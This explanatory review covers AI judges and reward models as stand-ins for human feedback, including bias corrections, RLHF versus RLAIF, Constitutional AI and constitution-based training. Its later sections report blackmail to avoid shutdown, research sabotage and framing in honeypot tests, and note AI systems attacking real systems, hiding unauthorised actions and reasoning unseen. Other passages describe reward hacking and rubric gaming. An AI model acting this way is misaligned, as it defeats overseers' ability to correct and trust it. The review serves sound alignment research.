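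*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, tested one frontier model as a judge and found that it still showed the biases described in earlier work. Developers can correct some biases individually, such as by showing each pair of answers in both orders, but Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and correct them all.

An agreement rate does not measure the direction of a judge's errors. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 20% of answers. Its overall approval rate is exactly right if half of its errors are wrongful approvals and half are wrongful rejections, but 20 points too high if they are all wrongful approvals. A judge with 80% agreement could therefore overrate one model by 20 points and underrate another by 20, so its ranking of the two is guaranteed to be correct only if their true approval rates differ by more than 40 points. Leading models often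 differ by a few points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge would need more than 99% agreement on every model to guarantee a correct ranking of models that close from agreement alone.

A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks a 100-question true-or-false exam by comparing each model's answers with its own, which are right on 80 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and five more, while model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Model A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it matches the judge on 95 questions. Model B shares only five, so it matches on 85. The judge therefore scores model A ten points above model B, although model A got ten fewer questions right. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. They used Llama-3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which it was right on 79% of the questions, and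 the resulting ranking put the ten best models badly out of order.

### Losing the minority

According to the abstract of a 2025 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, annotators often disagree because they hold different views, not because one of them made a mistake.

Common ways of preparing data hide this. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five people judged each pair of answers, and the developers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests its reward models on the official labels of another dataset, MultiPref, which come from majority votes. A predictor's score on such labels doesn't drop when it fails to predict the judgements that were outvoted or filtered out.

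The standard reward model has the same difficulty during training, since it gives each answer one score for everybody. Shen, Yao and colleagues prove in *MiCRo* that when subgroups of a population have different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model always has some error. Suppose that in the earlier population, the same 70% always prefer the short answer and the same 30% always prefer the long one. The best-fitting scores differ by 0.85 points, which gives the short answer a 70% chance of winning. That matches the population as a whole, but each person's chance of preferring the short answer is either 0 or 100%. A policy that maximises the score writes short answers for everyone, so 30% of users always get the answer they like less. Shen and colleagues instead model a mixture of preferences and use the context to decide which part of the mixture applies.

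### Dividing cases between people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer could send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They accepted the AI verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters otherwise.

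People handled 280 sentences under this rule. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of them and people on 71.3%, so accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI rater had found. Showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence worked less well, because people relied on the AI too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm.

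The gain almost disappeared on a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues gave more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, questions on topics including general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. Routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor guide because it was similar for right and wrong answers.

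Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers on the items where its confidence was lowest. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. On items the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This result is discouraging for oversight, since the main reason to involve a person is to catch the model's mistakes.

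Routing has done better at producing training data. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons labelled by both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on various mixtures of the two kinds of label, then fitted a regression that predicts a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from the kinds of prompt that went to people. They simulated many mixtures and chose the one with the highest predicted score. The chosen mixtures beat purely human and purely AI labels by 7–13% on RewardBench. Miranda (2024) reports, in a summary for the Allen Institute for AI also titled *Hybrid preferences*, that about 37% human labels were enough to beat an all-human set on MultiPref.

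The regression was fitted to RewardBench scores, which partly explains its success on that test. In a separate test, best-of-n selection, the advantage was 2–3%. Prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern gained most from human labels. Miranda suggests that simple cases don't need a person, and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

Developers need a randomly drawn audit sample to estimate a judge's overall error. The cases routed to people are the hard ones, so the error rate on them is higher than the overall rate. In the fact-checking study, the AI rater was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences that went to people and on 12.3% of the full set.

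### Correcting an average with an audit sample

A small audit sample can correct a predictor's average over a large number of cases:

corrected mean = mean prediction on all cases + mean of (human verdict − prediction) on audited cases

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. The developer picks 200 of them at random and asks people for their verdicts, with these results:

| | People approve | People reject | Total |
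|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 64% | 15% | 79% |
| Judge rejects | 4% | 17% | 21% |
| Total | 68% | 32% | 100% |

People approve 68% of the audited answers and the judge approves 79%, so the judge overstates approval by 11 points. Subtracting 11 points from the judge's 80% approval rate on all 10,000 answers gives a corrected rate of 69%. The judge overstates approval even though it agrees with people on 81% of the audited answers, about the same rate as GPT-4 in 2023, because 15 of every 19 errors are approvals of answers that people rejected.

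The correction has its own uncertainty. For each audited answer, the human verdict minus the prediction is −1 in 15% of cases, +1 in 4% and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.15 + 0.04 − 0.11², or 0.178. Dividing this by 200, adding 0.16/10,000 for the variance of the judge's average and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 3.0 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 68% with a standard error of 3.3 points. The judge's uncorrected 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but it is about 11 points too high.

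In this example, combining 10,000 predictions with the audit's 200 human verdicts gives a standard error of 3.0, about the same as 240 human verdicts alone. Using a million predictions would barely reduce it further, but doubling the audit to 400 answers would cut it to 2.1.

The formula gives the predictions full weight, which is rarely best. A more general version starts from the human average on the audited cases and adds λ times the difference between the judge's average on all cases and its average on the audited ones. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human average. The best value here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 68.6% with a standard error of 2.8 points, as precise as 280 human verdicts alone.

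Xia and colleagues trace this kind of correction, which machine-learning researchers call *prediction-powered inference*, to survey statistics of the 1970s. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the example, the judge approves 94% of the answers that people approve (64 of 68) and 47% of those they reject (15 of 32). If people would approve a share b of all 10,000 answers, the judge should approve 0.94b + 0.47(1 − b) of them. Setting that equal to 0.80 gives a b of about 70%.

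Both methods correct towards the verdicts of the people who did the audit, so neither removes an error that the judge and the auditors share.

### Why the saving is limited

For approve-or-reject verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a share ρ², however many predictions it uses. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.29, so a developer can reduce the number of human labels by at most 29%.

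They then consider a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges, meaning that it disagrees with people at least as often as the model produces a bad answer. If the judge also agrees with people at least half the time, ρ² is at most one half, and predictions can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half.

If a model gives 10 bad answers in every 1,000 and a judge also makes 10 errors per 1,000, the judge at best catches all 10 bad answers and wrongly rejects 10 good ones. Half of its rejections are mistaken, and the saving is 49%. If it instead misses five bad answers and wrongly rejects five good ones, the saving falls to about 25%. The judge agrees with people 99% of the time in both cases, but its errors are as common as the failures the developer is trying to count.

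The same limit holds if the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, at least for prediction-powered inference. The limit is looser for better judges, and one that makes half as many errors as the model could cut the labels needed to a quarter. Dorner and colleagues therefore expect larger savings where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

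The experiments mostly showed smaller savings than the limit allows. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, yes-or-no verdicts saved less than half the human labels except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. These models are now old, but the theorem concerns only how the judge compares with the model it judges, so it covers a developer testing its newest model with an older judge.

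A developer also can't audit once and reuse the correction, because a judge's bias can differ widely from one model to another. Dorner and colleagues add that their results apply to any imperfect evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. So expert verdicts on an audit sample could correct the average of ordinary raters' verdicts, with the same limit on the saving.

### Putting the correction into training

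Researchers have also applied the correction to training itself. In place of an average approval rate, they correct the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = mean loss using AI labels on all pairs + mean of (loss using the human label − loss using the AI label) on pairs with human labels

Pham and colleagues use this loss in DPO and call the result DeDPO. They show that it amounts to changing the labels. A pair with no human label keeps its AI label. On a pair that people have labelled, training uses

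AI label + (all pairs ÷ human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

Suppose people label a quarter of the image pairs, with 1 meaning the second image is better and 0 meaning the first is. If the AI label is 0 and the human label is 1, training uses 0 + 4 × (1 − 0), or 4. This correction is deliberately too large for the one pair because it also accounts for similar errors on three unlabelled pairs. Where the two labels agree, training uses the AI label unchanged. In the experiments, half of every training batch had human labels, so the multiplier was 2.

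If two assumptions hold, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that human labels on every pair would give, however poor the AI labels are. First, the pairs that people label must be a random sample, or one drawn with known probabilities. Second, the AI labeller must not have learned from those same human labels. Otherwise it would reproduce them, leaving no differences to correct, while still making errors on other pairs.

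Pham and colleagues trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from Qwen2.5-VL. On the dataset where Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people 83% of the time, the larger generator's average PickScore was 22.61 when they mixed the labels without correction, 22.83 with the correction, and 22.84 when people labeled all 5,000 pairs. Where agreement was 93%, the correction added only 0.03. It also added little (0.05, for the smaller generator) when the generator being trained supplied its own labels, as expected under the second assumption.

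PickScore is itself a predictor and was used to help choose the training pairs, so the blind test with about 20 human raters is better evidence. That test also showed an improvement from the correction, but a modest one. Excluding ties, the raters preferred the corrected generator to the uncorrected one 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. They preferred the generator trained entirely on human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time overall.

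Text models raise a further problem because people have often labelled answers from a different model. In DB-DPO, Xia and colleagues weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely the current source of answers is to produce it than the source people judged. A pair that the current source would produce three times as often counts three times in the correction. The weights can work only if the human-labelled data include every kind of answer that the current source produces. The method's guarantee also assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices.

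DB-DPO was tested on AI judges deliberately biased towards the first answer, longer summaries or the judge's own style. These judges agreed with the target labels only 63–67% of the time. When 20% of the pairs had target labels, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 71.8% to 74.6%, compared with 81.6% when all pairs had them. In dialogue, the corresponding share rose from 57.0% to 59.7%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points on each figure.

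The target labels in these experiments came from models rather than people. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier supplied them for a third task. Haiku also judged the results above. The gains were smaller, at 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue, when the judge was a GPT model that had played no part in training. The experiments show that a few labels from one model can offset another model's known bias, but not how well the method works with inconsistent human raters.

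### Accepting some bias

An unbiased correction can be very noisy when there are few human labels. Frankel and colleagues argue that it is sometimes better to leave part of the bias in. Their method, ABC-Align, works on the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model. It combines three gradients:

g = a × (human labels) + b × (AI labels on pairs without human labels) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels on the human-labelled pairs)

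The remaining bias is 1 − a times the bias of the AI labels. Unbiased methods fix a at 1 and adjust only b, and Frankel and colleagues prove that their noise then has a floor that more AI labels can't lower. With abundant AI labels, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI labels' bias, n is the number of human labels in the batch and S is the part of the human signal's variance that the AI labels cannot explain. If S is 1 and B² is 0.01, the best a is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.9 with 900. If the AI labels have no bias, a is zero and the human labels drop out. In practice nobody knows B or S, so ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training. To estimate how the bias affects the gradient, it splits each human-labelled batch in two and compares the human-label gradient on one half with the difference between the human-label and AI-label gradients on the other.

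Frankel and colleagues report large gains from ABC-Align. They trained reward models with trusted labels on 1% of the data and AI labels that were wrong 20% of the time. ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 70% for an unbiased method and 64% for the trusted labels alone. In DPO with 5% trusted labels and a 10% error rate, ABC-Align reached 72% and the unbiased method reached 69%.

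These simulated errors came from flipping labels at random, so they lacked the consistent bias that makes real judges' errors a problem. The DPO experiment also used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

One experiment did use real reward models as the source of AI labels, and ABC-Align again came first, but the results are odd. A labeller that agreed with the reference 74% of the time produced a more accurate reward model (78%) than one that agreed 82% of the time (76%). Even a labeller with random parameters, at 50% agreement, raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Its labels should contain no useful information, so some of the improvement probably came from something else.

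Uncorrected bias is also riskier in training than in measurement. Noise tends to cancel out across training steps, but bias pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantee retains a bias term, and describe a variant in which that term shrinks towards zero.

### Why fixed data cannot settle the matter

Every figure so far describes a predictor on a particular set of answers. Once a policy trains against the predictor, it produces more answers that the predictor overrates, as in the earlier best-of-1,000 example.

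A correction can fail for the same reason. Suppose the developer in the worked example trains the policy until the judge approves 95% of its answers. Subtracting the 11 points found in the old audit suggests that people would approve 84%. But that audit, though accurate, measured the policy's earlier answers. If the policy has since improved its score mainly by writing longer answers that only the judge likes, people might still approve 68%.

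Reweighting old human labels helps only while the new answers resemble the old ones. Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, generates fresh answers at every step and corrects the AI verdicts on them with a fixed set of labelled pairs. As the policy's answers become less like those pairs, a few pairs can get very large weights and make the correction erratic. Xia and colleagues therefore kept every weight between 0.8 and 1.25 in their experiments, although their theory assumes no such limits. This keeps training stable, but it also prevents any labelled pair from counting for much more than another, even when only one pair resembles what the policy now writes.

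Frankel and colleagues used fresh labels when training a policy by reinforcement learning to solve school mathematics problems. At each step, a reward model scored all of the policy's new solutions, and a less noisy automatic answer check scored some of them. The researchers re-estimated the bias each time from the solutions that had both scores. With checked answers for 5% of the problems, the policy solved 72.1% of new problems, 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with the unbiased method.

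A computer can check arithmetic at every training step with very little computation. When the trusted verdict has to come from a person, auditing 200 answers at each of 50 points in training would take 10,000 human verdicts. Dorner and colleagues' limit on how many human verdicts predictions can save applies to each audit separately.

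## Training experiments that compare human feedback, AI feedback and self-critique

Researchers can see how a predictor's errors affect a policy by training similar models on verdicts from different sources and comparing the results. In almost all of these experiments, the human feedback also reaches the policy through a reward model, so they mostly compare one predictor with another rather than with a person who judges every answer. The experiments can show that AI feedback is as good as human feedback only if people, not an AI judge, compare the finished models.

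### Human labels and perfect labels

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared training on labels from human contractors with training on labels from a program. Each game or robot simulator kept a true score that the agent could not see. In some runs, a contractor compared clips of play. In others, a program always chose the clip with the higher true score. These *synthetic labels* contain no verdict error, provided the score is what really matters. Each run trained a reward predictor on one kind of label, and the researchers used the true score to measure how well the finished agents had done, without human judges.

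Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons and on synthetic ones generated from the true score. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that human labels were less effective there because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels in some parts of the game. In Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge. Each human result came from a single run, so the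 figures for individual tasks are rough.

Human feedback sometimes trained an agent better than the true score did. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it learns almost nothing from the score. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outscored one trained on the score itself.

Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when a predictor stops learning, by collecting all the comparisons (about 5,000 per Atari game) at the beginning of training. Normally they collected comparisons throughout training. For each Atari game, the first 500 came from an agent playing at random and the rest from the agent as it improved. The rate of collection had roughly halved after five million frames, and the predictor trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons.

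Agents trained on the fixed predictor did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. A random player loses far more points than it wins, so the predictor probably learned a lot about losing and little about winning from the early clips. The labels in these runs were synthetic and all correct, so human error did not cause the predictor's failure on kinds of play missing from its training data. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during training and not just before it.

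Ibarz, Leike and colleagues later added expert demonstrations to the comparisons (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). Their agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but reward hacking occurred again.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harm. They instead wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

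The first stage is self-critique. Bai and colleagues started with a model they had already trained on human feedback to be helpful but not harmless. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it typically complied. They then told it to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer accordingly. In the wifi example, the first answer recommends a hacking app and the revision advises against getting into the neighbour's wifi at all. The model revised its answer four times for each of 182,831 prompts, using a principle picked at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, together with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

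In the second stage, which used AI comparisons, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model then judged the answers against a randomly chosen principle, in a multiple-choice format. Its probabilities became the labels, so a 70% chance that answer A was better gave a label of 0.7. The team fitted a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) to these labels and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

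In one variant, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100% for nearly every choice, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. A 99% probability for answer A, for example, became a label of 60%. Without this limit, the trained models gave more extreme answers.

Constitutional AI replaced human verdicts only on harm. For helpfulness, its preference model learned from 135,296 human comparisons, about 43% of its data. Human feedback had also trained the helpful model that wrote the critiques, and people wrote the principles and worked examples that guided the models.

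Crowdworkers judged the finished models by talking to two at once and choosing the better reply. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI comparisons less harmful than those trained on human feedback. The model fine-tuned only on revisions from self-critique was less harmful than the purely helpful model but more harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and it was less helpful than both.

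The comparison was slightly unfair to human feedback. In Anthropic's earlier work, the people who labelled harm simply chose the more harmless answer, which probably taught the preference model to reward evasive replies such as a flat refusal to discuss the subject. By the final test, Anthropic had changed its instructions to tell crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. It had trained the constitutional models to meet this new standard, but the human-feedback model to meet the old one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the change in instructions probably lowered the human-feedback model's score.

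So the experiment doesn't show that AI labels beat human labels collected under the same instructions. It is better evidence for another advantage of written principles, which is that a developer can change the standard by editing a few sentences, without paying for a new set of human comparisons. When early versions of the model were too quick to accuse users of bad intentions, the team rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the answers seemed to improve. (Too much training on the AI comparisons also produced stock phrases of reassurance, an early case of overoptimisation.)

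The importance of the critiques is less clear. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models revised their answers almost as well without writing one first. A preference model trained on human comparisons scored the revisions in that test, so the test measured predicted human verdicts. The same kind of model gave each successive revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness.

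### The same answers, labelled by people and by a model

To isolate the effect of the labels, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared training on human and AI verdicts about the same answers in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They used three public collections of paired answers that people had already compared: the Reddit summaries gathered by Stiennon and colleagues, and two sets of Anthropic dialogues, one about helpfulness and one about harm. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs, showing it each pair in both orders and averaging the results. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra Small.

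Human raters compared the finished models on summaries and helpful dialogue:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. For the third task, raters marked each answer as harmless or harmful. The share marked harmless was 88% for the model trained on AI feedback, 76% for the one trained on human feedback and 64% for the starting model.

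This is the best evidence here that AI labels can replace human ones, because people judged the two policies, which differed mainly in whether humans or an AI had labelled the pairs. The labels themselves differed surprisingly often. PaLM 2 Large matched the human labels on 78% of the summary pairs where the human annotators had been confident, and on about 70% of dialogue pairs. Many of the disagreements were probably over answers of similar quality, where the choice makes little difference to the policy.

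A weaker judge also did surprisingly well. PaLM 2 Extra Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, but raters still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the large judge. But when Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well the AI labels matched people's, the one with the better labels won significantly more often. The agreement figures in the previous section are therefore some guide to the quality of the finished policy, but not enough to predict it.

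The harmlessness result needs more caution because the harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, and an assistant that refused every request would score 100%. The problem with Bai and colleagues' comparison doesn't apply here, though, because if the human labels had taught the policy to be evasive, that should have raised its harmless rate.

Lee and colleagues also read the summaries and found that the model trained on human feedback sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of the person who wrote the post, while the one trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But when raters compared 70 examples without knowing which model wrote which, there was no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Both models wrote longer answers than the starting model, and kept their advantage over it after a correction for length. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human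 Preferences, neither kind of feedback led to a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone. Miranda and colleagues got better results from mixtures by choosing which cases to send to people, so how a developer combines the labels may matter. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

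*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes how Li and colleagues (2024) developed a hybrid of human and AI feedback after findings that AI feedback alone made models more harmless but sometimes less correct.

### Leaving out the reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no reward model, which they call direct RLAIF. An AI judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. Instead of taking the judge's most likely score, the method averages over all ten:

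score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

where P(7), for example, is the probability the judge gives to a score of 7. If the judge gives 20% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the answer scores 7.1. The method then rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36.

With PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge in both cases, raters preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from a policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a general-purpose judge is not fitted to the starting policy's answers, so it can't become out of date as the predictor in Pong did. But the judge can still be wrong about new kinds of answer, and direct scoring gives it no human verdicts to learn from.

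In the dialogue task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Human raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. Training a model on its own verdicts about its answers can therefore improve it, at least over a short period and on a task where people can easily tell good answers from bad ones.

### A better judge or a better teacher

An AI judge that is stronger than the policy could also write the training answers itself. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked which use of the stronger model is better. They noticed that many public projects first trained a model to imitate GPT-3.5 and then improved it with feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The improvement might come from the feedback itself or simply from introducing a stronger model.

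The researchers trained each of several open models, including Llama and Mistral, in two ways on the same requests. In the first, the model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then learned from GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the other 90% through direct preference optimization (DPO). In the second, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all of the requests and received no feedback.

Training with feedback raised the success rate of most models by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 without feedback did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

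To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Comparisons between the student's own answers could only move it towards the best of them, which were seldom as good as the teacher's usual answer, so copying the teacher gave a better average. Feedback could work better than copying if the student sometimes produced better answers than the teacher's.

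Only an AI judged the finished models, comparing their answers with those of an older version of GPT-3 on the same 805 requests. The judge was always the model that had given the feedback, and it used the same instructions. That should have favoured the models trained on feedback, so their failure to win is informative. But AI judges' preference for answers like their own may have helped the models that imitated GPT-4. Human judges might have found a smaller or larger gap between the two methods.

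The study also had no human-feedback group, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying its conclusion to RLHF. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and contractors paid to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, so human comparisons can teach a model things that human examples did not. For an AI, writing one answer may take less computation than comparing two, because it has to read both to compare them.

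The finding affects how to read Lee and colleagues' results. Their large judge was much stronger than the policy, so a policy trained to imitate the judge's summaries might have improved just as much over the starting model. Their comparison between human and AI labels is unaffected, because both policies had the same starting point. Imitation also doesn't explain the dialogue experiment in which the policy was its own judge, since the policy improved without a stronger model to imitate.

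### Rules and rubrics

For some tasks, instead of predicting human verdicts, a developer can reward outputs that pass a fixed test, a method called *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. The test may be closer to a considered verdict than any rater's opinion, since anyone with enough time would agree on whether a sum is right.

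The test covers only part of what people care about. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker that grades only final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound proof. A policy can then learn to guess and to make up reasoning that seems to support the guess. It may also misuse its tools.

A *rubric* extends the idea to answers that no program can check, by giving an AI judge a list of criteria to mark one at a time. For the question about taking two medicines together, the judge might give points for naming the dangerous interaction, saying how serious it is and advising the user to speak to a pharmacist. OpenAI's rule-checking classifiers for GPT-4 worked similarly.

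Splitting a verdict into smaller questions makes it easier to see why an answer got its score, but it can also make the score easier to game. A policy could earn the third point in the example by adding the same sentence about pharmacists to every medical answer. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings where a policy can exploit a judge's blind spots or hide its errors. They describe the target in RLAIF as one model's approximation of human values, compressed into a score, so that the policy inherits the judge's mistakes. A rubric narrows the judge's task, but the judge must still decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and whoever writes the criteria has great influence.

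### How Anthropic now uses its constitution

In 2022 Anthropic used its principles mainly as instructions to a model that revised or compared answers. By 2026 the constitution had become a description of Claude's character and values, and the company was training Claude to know and understand it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. Claude first trains on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. It then learns from example answers that follow the constitution in difficult situations. Finally, it undergoes reinforcement learning in a wide range of settings. Anthropic has applied these methods to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5.

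The work began with a failure in fictional tests, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, in which the model didn't use tools or act by itself. Human or AI feedback on chat answers had taught it how to behave in chat, but this didn't carry over well to using tools and acting by itself.

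To measure the problem, they used *honeypots*, invented situations that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The team then fine-tuned it on different kinds of AI-written examples:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
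|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, an AI judge checked that the model in each example had resisted the temptation to misbehave. The team also tried selecting examples with the preference model from Claude's RLHF training, which worked even worse. They believe the preference model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations. Like the fixed predictor in Pong, it was scoring cases unlike those it was trained on.

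In the last row's training examples, a user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice, whereas in the test Claude has the dilemma and must act. Training on honeypots reduced misbehaviour on honeypots but did not improve results on a separate automated audit. Training on advice gave the best overall score on an earlier version of that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike its training.

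Self-critique was crucial to producing the advice. Claude wrote a first answer under instructions to follow the constitution. It was then given the relevant section of the constitution, reviewed the conversation, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. When the team left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' finding that large models hardly needed to write critiques, because the models in their test still revised their answers.

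Training on documents and stories also helped. A model that trained on a large set of them before its chat training committed blackmail in 19% of tests, compared with 65% for a model that had only the chat training. Few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the team added descriptions of irrelevant tools to harmful chat requests. This small amount of variety made honeypot results improve faster.

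However, the models did not fully adopt the character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one honeypot when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained in Opus 4.5.

These results show that a model's revisions of its own answers can sharply reduce some kinds of misbehaviour, and that models learn more from explanations than from examples of good conduct alone. They can't show that self-critique is as good as human feedback, because none of the experiments included a group trained on human verdicts about the same situations. All of the results also come from automated tests on older and smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. Developers still need a way to make sure the rewards agree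 with the constitution.

A more pessimistic assessment came from the same company seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a remark in a statement of research priorities, not an experimental result, but it covers more situations than the honeypots did. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

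Bai and colleagues hoped that an AI judge's written reasoning would make its verdicts easier to check. Lindsey reports with concern that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a judge can do the same, its written explanation may leave out the real grounds for its verdict. His team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

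## Experiments that optimise hard against a predictor

Comparing finished models shows how good they are, but not whether quality was still rising or already falling when training stopped. To find out, researchers train a policy against one predictor for longer than a careful developer would. At intervals, they score its outputs with a better measure not used in training, such as people's verdicts, a stronger model or, in mathematics, the correct answers. If the policy is overoptimised, the predictor's score keeps rising while the better measure levels off and then falls.

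### From human raters to a "gold" model

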